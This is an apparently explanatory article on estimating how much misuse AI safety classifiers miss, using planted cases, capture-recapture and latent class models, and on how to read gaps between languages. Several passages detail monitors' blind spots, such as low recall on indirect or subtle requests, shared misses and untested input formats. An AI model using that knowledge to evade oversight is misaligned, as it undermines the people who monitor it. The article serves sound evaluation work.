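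*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) used this design to test conversational AI systems on 300 pairs of prompts per system. The prompts in each pair differed only in one descriptor, which presented the other person as either an intimate partner (such as "my wife") or someone with no intimate relationship to the user. The descriptors came from two pools of four, so that no single word could account for a difference.

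Few attributes of a request can change without affecting others. Lengthening a request, for example, adds words that may make it look more or less harmful.

### Functional tests

A functional test is a group of planted cases that all check one ability, such as telling a slur from a reclaimed slur. The best-known example is HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2021 for hate-speech detectors. According to *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), it contains 2,563 hateful and 1,165 non-hateful cases. The cases come from templates, so the same sentence can test a detector on seven target groups.

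Many of the non-hateful cases in HateCheck look like hate. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three language models on HateCheck, and the models misclassified 77% to 94% of the cases in which someone quotes hate speech to condemn it. The same models did far better on most other tests, so an overall score would have hidden this.

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) is a successor that covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Translators and language models turned 655 English templates into these languages, and local experts chose the target groups. Native speakers then checked 16,415 of the resulting cases, with three people reading each one. About 5% made no sense because of translation errors or cultural mismatches. The researchers kept the 13,579 cases (83%) that all three readers gave the intended label and none found unnatural or unclear.

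A language model also wrote 19,802 cases in more colloquial language. Native speakers checked only 400 of these, and 72% met the standard. The Indonesian cases scored just 0.47 out of 1 for testing the intended ability. OpenAI's o3, the best model on the Indonesian templates, had an F1 score of 89 on them and 82 on the generated cases. With so many faulty cases, it's hard to know how much of that drop comes from harder language and how much from wrong labels. Safety training also stops language models from writing some hateful content, so generated sets may leave out certain kinds of hate.

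### Are the planted cases realistic?

Suppose the invented service's misuse is either blatant or subtle, and the classifier catches 98% of the blatant cases and 18% of the subtle ones in every language. Subtle cases make up 10% of the misuse in English but 60% in other languages.

| | Blatant: caught / all | Subtle: caught / all | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,411 / 1,440 | 29 / 160 | 90% |
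| Other languages | 157 / 160 | 43 / 240 | 50% |

If the team plants 400 blatant cases in each language, it will measure a recall of about 98% everywhere, with a margin of just over one point. It would conclude that the classifier works equally well in every language, although the classifier misses half the real misuse outside English. Planting more blatant cases would narrow the margin but leave the estimate wrong. A set that was half blatant and half subtle would show 58% everywhere, which is also wrong both for English and for the other languages. Matched pairs would correctly show no difference between languages, because the language of a request has no effect here. The gap in real recall comes entirely from the mix of blatant and subtle cases in each language.

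Published results suggest that recall can differ this much between blatant and subtle cases. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) prepared 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, and language models and people checked that the intent stayed the same. Each classifier used a threshold at which it flagged 1% of harmless chatbot prompts.

| Classifier | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
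|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

The last classifier has the lowest recall on blunt requests and the highest on indirect ones, so the ranking of the classifiers depends on which cases the team plants. The language model these classifiers were meant to protect refused 635 of the 647 blunt requests by itself. A test made up of blunt requests therefore mostly measures recall on cases where a miss would do little harm.

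Planted cases may also be too familiar to the classifier. Qwen3Guard caught 91.0% of 1,300 harmful prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025). The paper suggests that the classifier may have learned the benchmarks' style or even trained on their prompts. The new prompts were also less explicit, so part of the drop may have the same cause as in Karne's results. A team can reduce familiarity by keeping its planted cases private and replacing them once developers have tuned the classifier on them.

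Other test sets may be harder than real traffic because they are designed to expose failures. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generated queries about self-harm and medical advice from detailed taxonomies of the two subjects. The four language models it tested failed on these queries up to five times as often as on queries written by people. Such queries are good for finding weaknesses, but the failure rate on them doesn't estimate the rate on real queries.

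One way to check realism is to compare planted cases with real ones. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) did this with 184 harmful posts from the forum 4chan and synthetic rewrites of them, and found no significant difference in its results. However, a moderation classifier had rated all the posts and rewrites as harmful, so the comparison leaves out the subtle cases that such a classifier misses, where planted and real cases are most likely to differ.

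Teams can also replay real incidents. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 68 publicly documented chatbot conversations that had gone wrong, wrote a corrected version of each, and ran both sets through ten moderation systems. Like the confirmed cases in a developer's files, these are incidents that somebody noticed, and only 15% involved intentional abuse. With 68 cases, the margin of error at 50% recall is about 12 percentage points.

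### Weighting by the real case mix

The remedy for an unrealistic mix is to measure recall separately for each type of case and weight the results by how common each type is in real misuse:

recall in a group = Σ (type's share of the group's misuse × recall on that type)

This gives 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90% for English and 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 18% = 50% for other languages.

Planted cases can supply the recall for each type, but each type's share of all misuse has to come from real traffic, including the misuse that the classifier missed. Among the 200 caught cases in other languages, 157 (78%) are blatant. Using that share in the formula would give a recall of 81%.

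The team can correct the shares by weighting each caught case by 1/S, as in the earlier examples. The 157 blatant cases then stand for 160, and the 43 subtle cases for about 240, which recovers the true mix without anyone reading an unflagged conversation. But this works only if the planted subtle cases are as hard to catch as the real ones. If the planted ones were easier and the classifier caught 30% of them, the team would estimate only 144 subtle cases and a recall of 66%. The method can't account for a type of misuse that nobody thought to plant and that the classifier never catches.

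A random sample of traffic avoids these problems, but experts would have to read about 15,000 conversations to find 30 real misuse cases in other languages. Estimating the mix of misuse types from those 30 cases would leave a margin of error of 14 points on recall, even if the team knew the recall on each type exactly. Counting how many of the 30 the classifier had caught would give a margin of 18 points. Thousands of planted cases improve the estimate only modestly here, because most of the uncertainty is about the mix.

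### Translated cases

Teams that want the same test in many languages usually translate it, and translation may soften the harm or lose it. Suppose a tenth of the translated cases are no longer harmful. A classifier that catches 98% of harmful cases in both languages, and correctly passes the harmless ones, will seem to have a recall of 88% on the translated test, and the team will report a ten-point language gap that doesn't exist.

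Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Translation?* that some types of harm survive translation almost intact while others are distorted or lost. To catch such cases, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used two language models to judge whether each translation kept the requested action, its target and any constraints. The judges accepted between 86.5% and 100% of the translated requests. At 86.5%, bad translations could account for a gap of more than ten percentage points.

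Translation may matter less than this suggests. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in a measure of how safety shifts between languages. English was also the least safe language in 22 of the model configurations tested, whereas bad translations should make the other languages look worse. The paper notes that only matched cases written by native speakers would settle the question.

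A translated test set reproduces the way English speakers ask for harmful things, even if the translation is perfect. If people elsewhere run different scams or use different slang, the set will have the wrong mix of cases, so some should come from native writers who know what misuse looks like in their own country.

### Planting in a live system

The Kepler researchers worked offline on stored data, while airports plant threats in live operation. Offline tests are cheaper and safer, but they can leave out part of the real system. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes classifiers that blocked nothing in one input format because the system never passed them those inputs. The same classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless text normally, so testing them alone on text would not have revealed the gap.

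A sensible compromise is to send a few hundred planted cases through the whole live system and many thousands through an offline copy of the classifier, then check that the two agree on the cases they share. Planted cases in the live system also test the human reviewers. People tend to overlook things they rarely see, so these cases may keep reviewers alert as well as measure how much they miss.

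Planting test cases in live traffic has its own drawbacks. If the classifier misses a planted case, the model may write a harmful answer that the team then has to contain. Planted cases also tend to come from new accounts with no history, and some systems treat these accounts differently from established ones.

Unmarked planted cases also distort the figures on real misuse. Adding 400 of them to the invented service's 2,000 real cases would make misuse look 20% more common. The team should keep a list of its planted cases where neither the classifier nor the reviewers can see it, and remove those cases before anyone calculates prevalence or trains a new classifier on the logs.

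## Can several imperfect detectors replace ground truth?

Planted cases may not resemble real misuse, and a random sample of real traffic contains only a few misses. A team can also learn about misses by running a second detector on the same traffic and comparing the results. The second detector will make mistakes too, so the team has to decide how much to trust it.

### Treating a stronger detector as the truth

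The simplest approach is to treat a better detector's verdicts as correct, much as astronomers measured what Gaia misses by comparing it with a deeper survey. Anthropic published a result of this kind in October 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. The system adds a short instruction to the conversation, and Claude writes a brief assessment covering whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, its priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and what led to the verdict. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more words.

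Users don't see the assessments, according to Business Today. The system has run since June on a large portion of Claude's traffic, and it flags conversations for later review without blocking anything.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier (a language model given written instructions) flagged as potentially harmful. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If half of the conversations the stronger classifier flagged were high-priority, self-assessment would have flagged only 62% of the other half.

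The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, and recall could be higher or lower. Suppose the reference classifier catches a share r of true misuse and never flags anything harmless. Self-assessment then catches 0.78r of all misuse from among the reference's catches. Of the 1 − r that the reference misses, it may catch anything from none to all, so

0.78r ≤ recall ≤ 0.78r + (1 − r)

| Share of misuse the reference catches | Lowest possible recall | Highest possible recall |
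|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 79% |
| 80% | 62% | 82% |
| 50% | 39% | 89% |

Self-assessment's recall is 78% only if it catches the same share of the misuse that the reference misses. It probably catches a smaller share, because both detectors are language models reading the same text, and a disguise that works on the stronger one may well work on the other. If r = 0.8, recall would then be between 62% and 78%.

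Some evidence points the other way. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and that it has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. They don't say how often self-assessment catches misuse that the reference misses, and the 1% false-positive rate doesn't show this either. If a reference found 1,600 of the invented service's 2,000 misuse cases and a detector flagged all of the other 400, those 400 would count as false positives and raise the detector's measured false-positive rate by 0.04 percentage points.

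The reference's false positives also distort agreement. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* warns that medical researchers who treat an imperfect reference as perfect can underestimate a new test's accuracy. Suppose the reference flags 2,000 conversations, of which 400 are harmless. A detector with 82% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, whose errors are unrelated to the reference's, would flag 1,312 of the 1,600 real cases and four of the harmless ones. It would then agree with the reference on only 66% of the flagged conversations, despite its 82% recall.

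A prompted frontier model is still a reasonable choice of reference. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* tested commercial systems for supervising chatbots and found that a frontier language model did significantly better when simply asked to monitor the same inputs. But the commercial systems performed poorly, so beating them is weak evidence that a model catches nearly everything.

### Capture-recapture

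Reading the 78% as recall means assuming that self-assessment catches the same share of the cases the reference found as of those it missed. Biologists make the same assumption when they estimate the size of an animal population. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, they catch and tag n₁ animals, release them, and later catch n₂. If every animal is equally likely to be caught, the tagged share of the second catch should be about the same as the tagged share of the whole population. With m for the number of tagged animals in the second catch and N for the population,

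m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N

and therefore

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

For misuse, n₁ is the number of true cases that the classifier catches, n₂ the number that a second detector catches, and m the number that both catch. The classifier's estimated recall, n₁ / N, equals m / n₂, the share of the second detector's catches that the classifier also catches. This estimate requires that the second detector's catches be no easier or harder for the classifier to catch than other misuse, but the second detector doesn't have to be stronger than the classifier.

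The formula fails when the detectors have no catches in common, because it divides by zero. Chapman's version avoids this:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

If one detector catches ten cases and the other catches eight, with one case in common, the basic formula gives an estimated total of 80 and Chapman's gives 48.5. This large difference is a sign that one shared case is too few to support any estimate. With hundreds of shared cases, the two formulas give almost the same answer. With none, Chapman's gives 98.

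Software engineers use capture-recapture to estimate how many faults remain in a program, and *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) works out the statistics for two people searching separately for papers to include in a literature review. In both cases, the searchers can check each item they find. A team measuring misuse also has to check each item its detectors flag and remove the false alarms before counting the rest.

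Suppose the invented service adds a second detector with a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 60% of English misuse and 20% of non-English misuse, and within each group its detections are independent of the classifier's. After experts read all the flags, they have the following counts.

| | Classifier (n₁) | Second detector (n₂) | Both (m) | Estimated cases | True cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
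| English | 1,440 | 960 | 864 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Other languages | 200 | 80 | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| Pooled | 1,640 | 1,040 | 904 | 1,887 | 2,000 |

Estimating each group separately gives the right answer. Pooling them gives an estimate of 1,887 misuse cases and 87% recall, when the true values are 2,000 and 82%. The pooled estimate is wrong because both detectors do better in English. English makes up 92% of the second detector's catches but only 80% of all misuse, so the classifier's recall on those catches overstates its recall on all misuse.

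If the team had skipped the expert reading and put all the flags into the formula, it would have estimated about 127,600 misuse cases. That estimate would have been too high because the detectors' false alarms rarely fall on the same conversation and therefore inflate n₁ and n₂ far more than m.

With the false alarms removed, the separate estimates add up to a total with a standard error of about 40 cases. A random sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations estimated the misses with a standard error of 267. The team gets the extra precision by having experts read about 10,000 more flags and by assuming independence. The smaller standard error doesn't include the risk that this assumption is wrong.

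### Shared blind spots

The size of the error follows from the selection function. Let S₁ and S₂ be the chances that the classifier and the second detector catch a case with given attributes, and let R₁ and R₂ be their averages over all misuse. If the detectors are independent once the attributes are fixed, then on average

estimated recall = R₁ + Cov(S₁, S₂) / R₂

where the covariance, Cov, is positive when cases that are easy for one detector tend to be easy for the other. On the invented service, the covariance across languages is 0.0256. Dividing by 0.52, the second detector's overall recall, gives 0.05, which is the gap between 87% and 82%.

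The covariance is usually positive, because nearly any detector catches blatant requests, so capture-recapture usually overestimates recall. The covariance can also be negative, which makes the estimate too low. For example, if the second detector caught 20% of English misuse and 60% of misuse in other languages, the pooled estimate of the classifier's recall would be 73%, which is too low. This could happen to a developer that buys a detector to cover the languages its classifier handles badly.

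Splitting the traffic by language removes only the part of the covariance that comes from language. With the mix of blatant and subtle misuse from the planted-case example, the classifier catches 157 of 160 blatant cases and 43 of 240 subtle ones in other languages. If the second detector's 80 catches in those languages are 64 blatant and 16 subtle cases, the classifier would also catch about 63 of the blatant ones and three of the subtle ones, so m is 66. The estimated total is then 200 × 80 / 66, or 242 cases, which puts recall at 82.5% when it is actually 50%.

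The team could split the cases again by how blatant they are, but experts would have to sort them consistently, and subtle cases also vary in difficulty. Neither detector may be able to catch some misuse, for example because neither can process its format, and further splitting won't add those cases to the estimate.

OpenAI's image-generator test, in which the prompt and image checks missed some of the same images, gives a rough idea of capture-recapture's error on real data. The published percentages imply that, of the 685 violating images, the prompt check would have caught about 529 and the image check 598, with 469 caught by both. From these three counts alone, capture-recapture estimates 675 violations, which puts the prompt check's recall at 78%, compared with 77% from the grader's labels. The method is much less accurate for the images that got past both checks, estimating 17 when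 there were 27. One check examines a request and the other a picture, so they probably have fewer misses in common than two text classifiers would.

### A ceiling that doesn't need independence

Users give content moderators a second source of evidence when they appeal against removals and report posts that the platform left up. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) consider whether a platform could estimate how many posts it wrongly removes from the overlap between internal audits and successful appeals. They call the resulting estimate "unstable to the point of uselessness", because an obviously wrong removal is more likely both to look wrong to an auditor and to prompt an appeal, and because the chance of discovery varies sharply between cases.

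They propose using the counts as one-sided bounds. A removal that the platform reverses on the same evidence and under the same rules was wrongful, so there are at least as many wrongful removals as such reversals. In their illustration, a platform allows itself a 3% error rate and reverses 47,000 of a million removals, or 4.7%. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were made for reasons other than error, such as goodwill. The bound holds even if some users appeal more readily than others, although selective appeals make it looser.

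Confirmed reports put a similar limit on recall, because each one reveals a miss. With caught for the number of true cases that the classifier flags,

recall ≤ caught / (caught + confirmed misses)

In an earlier example, users of the invented service reported 200 unflagged conversations, of which 40 were misuse. The resulting figure of 98% is a correct upper limit on recall, though it was a badly wrong estimate. The second detector caught 136 cases that the classifier missed, which lowers the limit to 1,640 / 1,776, or 92%.

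If the service had promised 95% recall, those 136 cases would show that it had broken the promise, and 50 of them would have to be mislabelled to overturn that conclusion. The upper bound on recall holds however often the two detectors miss the same cases, but if they often do, the bound is far above the true recall. The bounds depend on the reviewers who confirm each error. Agarwal and colleagues note that a systematic misreading of the policy can affect the automated system, the appeal reviewers and the auditors alike.

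### Latent class models

Capture-recapture requires someone to confirm every detection. Latent class models need no reference labels, and they also estimate false alarms. They are called "latent" because nobody observes the true status of each case. Hui and Walter introduced the best-known version for medical tests, and veterinary researchers use it often. For example, *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* applies it to two blood tests, neither of which is reliable enough to serve as ground truth.

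The method needs two tests and two populations. There are six unknowns: the sensitivity of each test (Se₁ and Se₂), the specificity of each test (Sp₁ and Sp₂), and the prevalence in each population (p₁ and p₂). Every case falls into one of four groups, according to whether both tests are positive, only test 1, only test 2, or neither. The four counts in a population add up to its known size, so only three are free to vary, and two populations supply six free counts for the six unknowns. In population i,

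P(both positive) = Se₁Se₂pᵢ + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − pᵢ)

P(only test 1 positive) = Se₁(1 − Se₂)pᵢ + (1 − Sp₁)Sp₂(1 − pᵢ)

and the other two follow the same pattern.

Three assumptions make the equations solvable. Prevalence must differ between the populations. Each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations. The tests must also be conditionally independent, so that once we know a case's true status, one test's result doesn't help predict the other's.

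English and other languages would be a poor choice of populations for the invented service, because prevalence is 0.2% in both and recall differs between them. Suppose the team instead divides its English traffic into new and established accounts, with 800 misuse cases in each group.

| | Both flag | Only the classifier | Only the second detector | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts | 442 | 1,270 | 1,030 | 97,258 | 100,000 |
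| Established accounts | 502 | 7,210 | 6,970 | 685,318 | 700,000 |

New accounts have seven times the prevalence of established ones, and this contrast lets the model separate misuse from false alarms. Solving the equations gives recall of 90% and 60%, false-positive rates of 1%, and 800 misuse cases in each group, all without anyone reading a conversation. (Exchanging the labels "misuse" and "harmless" gives a second solution, which the team can discard because it has both detectors flagging harmless conversations more often than misuse.)

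This estimate is much noisier than one from capture-recapture. The estimate of the classifier's recall has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points from chance alone, compared with 2 points if experts had read the flags and removed the false alarms. The model also estimates six unknowns from only six free counts, so it can fit the data perfectly even when an assumption is false.

### Criticism of conditional independence

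Conditional independence is the assumption researchers criticise most. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, it often fails because the tests work in similar ways, or because every test detects severe disease more easily than mild disease. Ignoring this dependence can bias estimates of both accuracy and prevalence. The assumption may fail for two text classifiers for similar reasons, since they may have been trained on similar examples and both detect blatant misuse more easily than subtle misuse.

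The effect of dependence between the detectors varies with where it occurs. Suppose the classifier catches 98% of blatant English misuse and 18% of subtle misuse, as before, while the second detector catches 65% and 15%. Their overall recall in English is still 90% and 60%. The model fits the new counts perfectly, but it estimates recall at 96% and 64% and finds about 1,500 misuse cases when there are 1,600. Capture-recapture would give almost the same wrong estimates.

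Now suppose the detectors miss misuse independently of one another, but a tenth of each one's false alarms fall on the same harmless conversations, such as ones about news reports of bombings. The model still estimates recall correctly, but it reports nearly 3,000 misuse cases because it counts most of the shared false alarms as misuse. For a team that only needs recall, shared false alarms are therefore less of a concern than shared misses.

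*Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* notes that the OIE, the international animal health body, recommends latent class models for validating tests. The paper also warns that the estimates depend on which model the analyst chooses. The method seems useful when the analyst knows enough about how the tests work to defend a particular model, but misleading when the analyst assumes independence only because it is the default.

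### Dependence terms, a third detector and a small audit

One way to answer the criticism is to model the dependence. For misuse cases, the chance that both detectors flag becomes Se₁Se₂ + c, where c is a covariance, and harmless cases have their own covariance. The model then has eight unknowns but only six free counts, so the analyst needs outside knowledge. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* used four tests on sheep and goats. Two of the tests measured the same biological process, so the researchers allowed for dependence between them. They also allowed for dependence between the other two, but treated the two pairs as independent of each other. Developers know less about why two language models make the same mistake, so they would find it harder to justify a value for c. They could at least show how recall changes over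 a plausible range of values.

A third detector supplies more counts. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives Hui and Walter's condition for having enough of them. With R tests, the number of populations must be at least

R / (2ᴿ⁻¹ − 1)

which is two populations for two tests but only one for three. The team would no longer need two groups in which the classifier performs equally well. Three tests in one population still leave seven unknowns for seven free counts, however, and a third text classifier would probably share the blind spots of the first two.

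A detector of a different kind helps much more, even if it catches very little misuse. Suppose the invented service can identify accounts that paid with stolen cards, and these accounts are responsible for 5% of misuse, or 100 cases. If the classifier flags 82 of those cases, its estimated recall is 82%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Payment records don't depend on how a request is worded, so being subtle doesn't make a request less likely to be in this group. The estimate would still be too high if people with stolen cards tended toward misuse that is unusually easy to detect, such as bulk spam.

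A random sample is the only second detector that the team can guarantee is independent of the classifier, because it draws conversations without regard to their content or the classifier's score. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) compared capture-recapture with random sampling alone in simulations where test results were sometimes wrong. With 20 cases in a population of 200 and a random sample of 60, capture-recapture reduced the standard deviation of the estimated number of cases from 9.0 to 7.7. This gain is modest, and misuse is far rarer than the simulated disease, so a precise count of the classifier's misses would still take tens of thousands of labels.

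A much smaller audit can still show that a model is badly wrong. In the example with shared blind spots in other languages, the two detectors found 214 misuse cases between them, and capture-recapture estimated a total of 242. That implies both detectors missed 28 cases, but they actually missed 186. If experts read 5,000 random conversations in other languages that neither detector flagged, they should find 0.7 misuse cases on average if the estimate is right and 4.7 if 186 were missed. With 186 missed cases, they would find four or more about 70% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time if the estimate were right.

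The same audit would be nearly useless in English. Both detectors are weak on subtle requests, so the approximately 783,000 conversations that neither flags include 122 misuse cases. A sample of 5,000 would contain none of them almost half the time. Experts would have to read about 30,000 conversations to have as good a chance of exposing the error as in other languages.

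## When is a gap between input types a bias?

The invented service's classifier catches 90% of misuse in English and 50% in other languages. The classifier may handle other languages badly, but this gap could also come from differences in what people ask for, poor labels or luck. The table lists five possible causes of a gap in recall or false-positive rate, with a test for each.

| Cause | Test |
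|---|---|
| The classifier treats like cases differently | Plant matched pairs that differ only in the attribute |
| Scores run higher or lower in one group, so the same threshold has a different effect | Compare recall and false-positive rates together, then try a separate threshold |
| The case mix differs | Compare recall within each type of case |
| Labels are worse in one group | Have people who know the language or dialect relabel a random subset without seeing the classifier's verdict |
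| The sample is small | Calculate the margin of error for the difference |

Sample size is the quickest thing to check. If the classifier catches 45 of 50 planted cases in one language and 40 of 50 in another, the gap is 10 percentage points with a margin of error of 14 points, so it may be due to chance.

People usually call a gap a bias when similar cases are treated differently, and the cause may lie outside the classifier. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) notes that many moderation systems cap the length of the text they pass on. Some languages need more tokens (the word fragments that language models read) for the same content, so the cap cuts off more of it. Matched pairs of requests would reveal this problem only if the requests were long enough to reach the cap. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a different fault, in which a non-Latin script by itself raises a classifier's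 harm score. This raises both recall and false alarms, so a team that looked only at recall might mistake the fault for good performance.

### Splitting the gap by case mix

In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to work out how much of the difference between two groups' death rates comes from their different ages. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula, which splits a gap into two parts. For recall, they are

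composition part = Σ (average of the two groups' recall on a type) × (difference in that type's share)

rate part = Σ (average of the two groups' shares of a type) × (difference in recall on that type)

In the earlier example, recall is 98% on blatant misuse and 18% on subtle misuse in every language, and blatant cases make up 90% of misuse in English and 40% elsewhere. The composition part is

98% × (90% − 40%) + 18% × (10% − 60%) = 49 − 9 = 40 percentage points

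and the rate part is zero, so case mix accounts for the whole gap. Standardisation, which gives both groups the same mix, leads to the same conclusion. At the service's overall mix of 80% blatant cases, recall would be 82% in English and 82% in other languages.

Often both parts contribute to the gap. Suppose instead that 60% of misuse in other languages is blatant, and that the classifier catches 78% of those blatant cases and 8% of the subtle ones. Overall recall is still 50%, but the composition part of the gap is now 22.5 points and the rate part is 17.5.

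An attribute can have a large effect on recall and still contribute nothing to the composition part of the gap. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* notes that race may predict poverty well, yet a change in racial composition may explain little of the change in poverty between two years. On the invented service, misuse in other languages is much harder to catch in long conversations than in short ones, but long conversations make up a fifth of misuse in both language groups, so length adds nothing to the composition part.

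The two parts call for different remedies. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers usually respond to a large composition part by retraining on data reweighted to match the new group. When the rate part is large, the usual advice is to collect more data from that group. For the invented service, a large composition part would mean training on more subtle requests, and a large rate part would mean training on more requests in other languages. The paper also calculates confidence intervals for both parts, which a team needs because labelled cases from the weaker group are usually scarce.

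Kitagawa's formula averages the two groups' rates, but many researchers use one group's rates as the reference, and the choice of reference can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that on another service, long conversations make up 60% of misuse in English and 20% in other languages. The classifier catches 95% of long and 85% of short misuse in English, but 40% of long and 60% of short misuse in other languages. The difference in conversation length widens the recall gap by 4 points if English recall is the reference, but narrows it by 8 points if the other languages' recall is used instead.

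*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar et al., 2026) reports such reversals in data on men and women in intensive care. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, mortality was 3.5 points higher for men. The patients' condition on admission explained 2.1 points of this gap with women as the reference group and −0.7 points with men as the reference group, though the −0.7 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Across 139 subsets of the data, at least one part of the gap changed sign in 27 subsets under linear regression and in 76 under a pretrained transformer model. Only 2 and 19 of these reversals, respectively, were significant at the 5% level, so most could have been chance. The paper recommends always reporting both directions and warns that averaging two figures with opposite signs hides the disagreement.

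### When adjustment hides a real failing

Someone has to sort the cases into blatant and subtle, and their judgement may depend on the language. Suppose 360 of the 400 misuse cases in other languages are really blatant, the same 90% as in English. The experts read the cases in machine translation, which makes 200 of the blatant ones sound milder, so they record those 200 as subtle.

| Misuse in other languages | Recorded as | Caught / all |
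|---|---|---|
| Blatant | blatant | 157 / 160 |
| Blatant, softened in translation | subtle | 36 / 200 |
| Subtle | subtle | 7 / 40 |

The recorded figures are the same as before, with recall of 98% on "blatant" cases and 18% on "subtle" ones, so the adjusted gap is zero. But the classifier catches only 193 of the 360 requests that are actually blatant, or 54%, compared with 98% in English. The whole gap comes from the classifier treating similar requests differently. To guard against this, native speakers should judge how blatant each request is without seeing the classifier's result. Matched pairs of requests written by native speakers would also reveal the problem.

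Adjusting for more attributes does not solve this problem. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) considers groups that can be told apart from the input alone, as languages can. If a team adjusts for everything in the text, no English conversation matches a Thai one, and any gap will appear to come from the difference in texts. The team has to adjust for attributes that occur in both groups and justify each choice.

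Pfohl and colleagues nevertheless argue for adjusted comparisons. Even the best possible predictor will usually perform differently across groups when some groups have harder cases, so unequal performance is weak evidence of unfairness. They propose reweighting the whole population to match one group's mix of cases, then comparing performance on it with the group's actual performance. For other languages on the invented service, both figures would be 50%. But they warn that a badly fitted model can pass this test. A classifier trained on few subtle examples would miss subtle misuse in every language and show no adjusted gap, even though better training might have helped most in the languages with the most subtle misuse.

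The raw gap also harms people, whatever caused it. If a classifier misses half the fraud attempts in a language, the victims are harmed even if the attempts were subtle and hard to detect. The same applies to false alarms. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) notes that detectors of AI-written text often flag English essays by non-native speakers. It suggests that part of such gaps may come from the conditions in which a group usually writes, such as a formal register and a rigid template. A student who is flagged for following a template the teacher required is still accused of using AI.

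The raw gap is therefore the right figure for deciding who lacks protection and where to assign human reviewers. To decide what to fix, a developer needs the adjusted gap, which shows whether the classifier handles a language worse than English. A developer that published only the adjusted gap could report no gap on the invented service. A critic who saw only the raw gap might demand more training data in other languages, which would do little for recall if the problem were subtle requests.

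### Shifted scores and poor separation

A gap can also arise because scores in one group run lower across the board. A useful measure here is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen misuse case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 when the classifier ranks every pair correctly and 0.5 when it ranks them at random. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, define three versions, which compare a subgroup with the rest of the data (the background):

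- Subgroup AUC uses misuse and harmless cases from the subgroup only. A low value means that the classifier separates them poorly.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares misuse from the background with harmless cases from the subgroup. A low value points to false alarms in the subgroup.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless cases from the background with misuse from the subgroup. A low value points to misses in the subgroup.

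For example, suppose that the classifier's scores for misuse and for harmless traffic follow bell curves of equal spread. On English inputs, it has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which gives an AUC of 0.995. Recall in other languages could fall to 50% in two ways.

| Other languages | Recall | False-positive rate | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores run lower | 50% | 0.015% | 0.995 | above 0.999 | 0.950 |
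| Only misuse scores run lower | 50% | 1% | 0.950 | 0.995 | 0.950 |

In the first row, the classifier separates misuse from harmless traffic as well as it does in English, and a lower threshold would restore 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. In the second row, it separates the two less well, perhaps because the cases are harder. The invented service has a 1% false-positive rate in both language groups, so it fits the second row.

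Borkan and colleagues also define the Average Equality Gap, which compares subgroup scores with background scores, separately for misuse and harmless cases. It is one half minus the probability that a background case outscores a subgroup case, so it runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means neither group tends to score higher. For misuse, the gap would be −0.32 in both rows. For harmless cases, it would be −0.32 in the first row and zero in the second.

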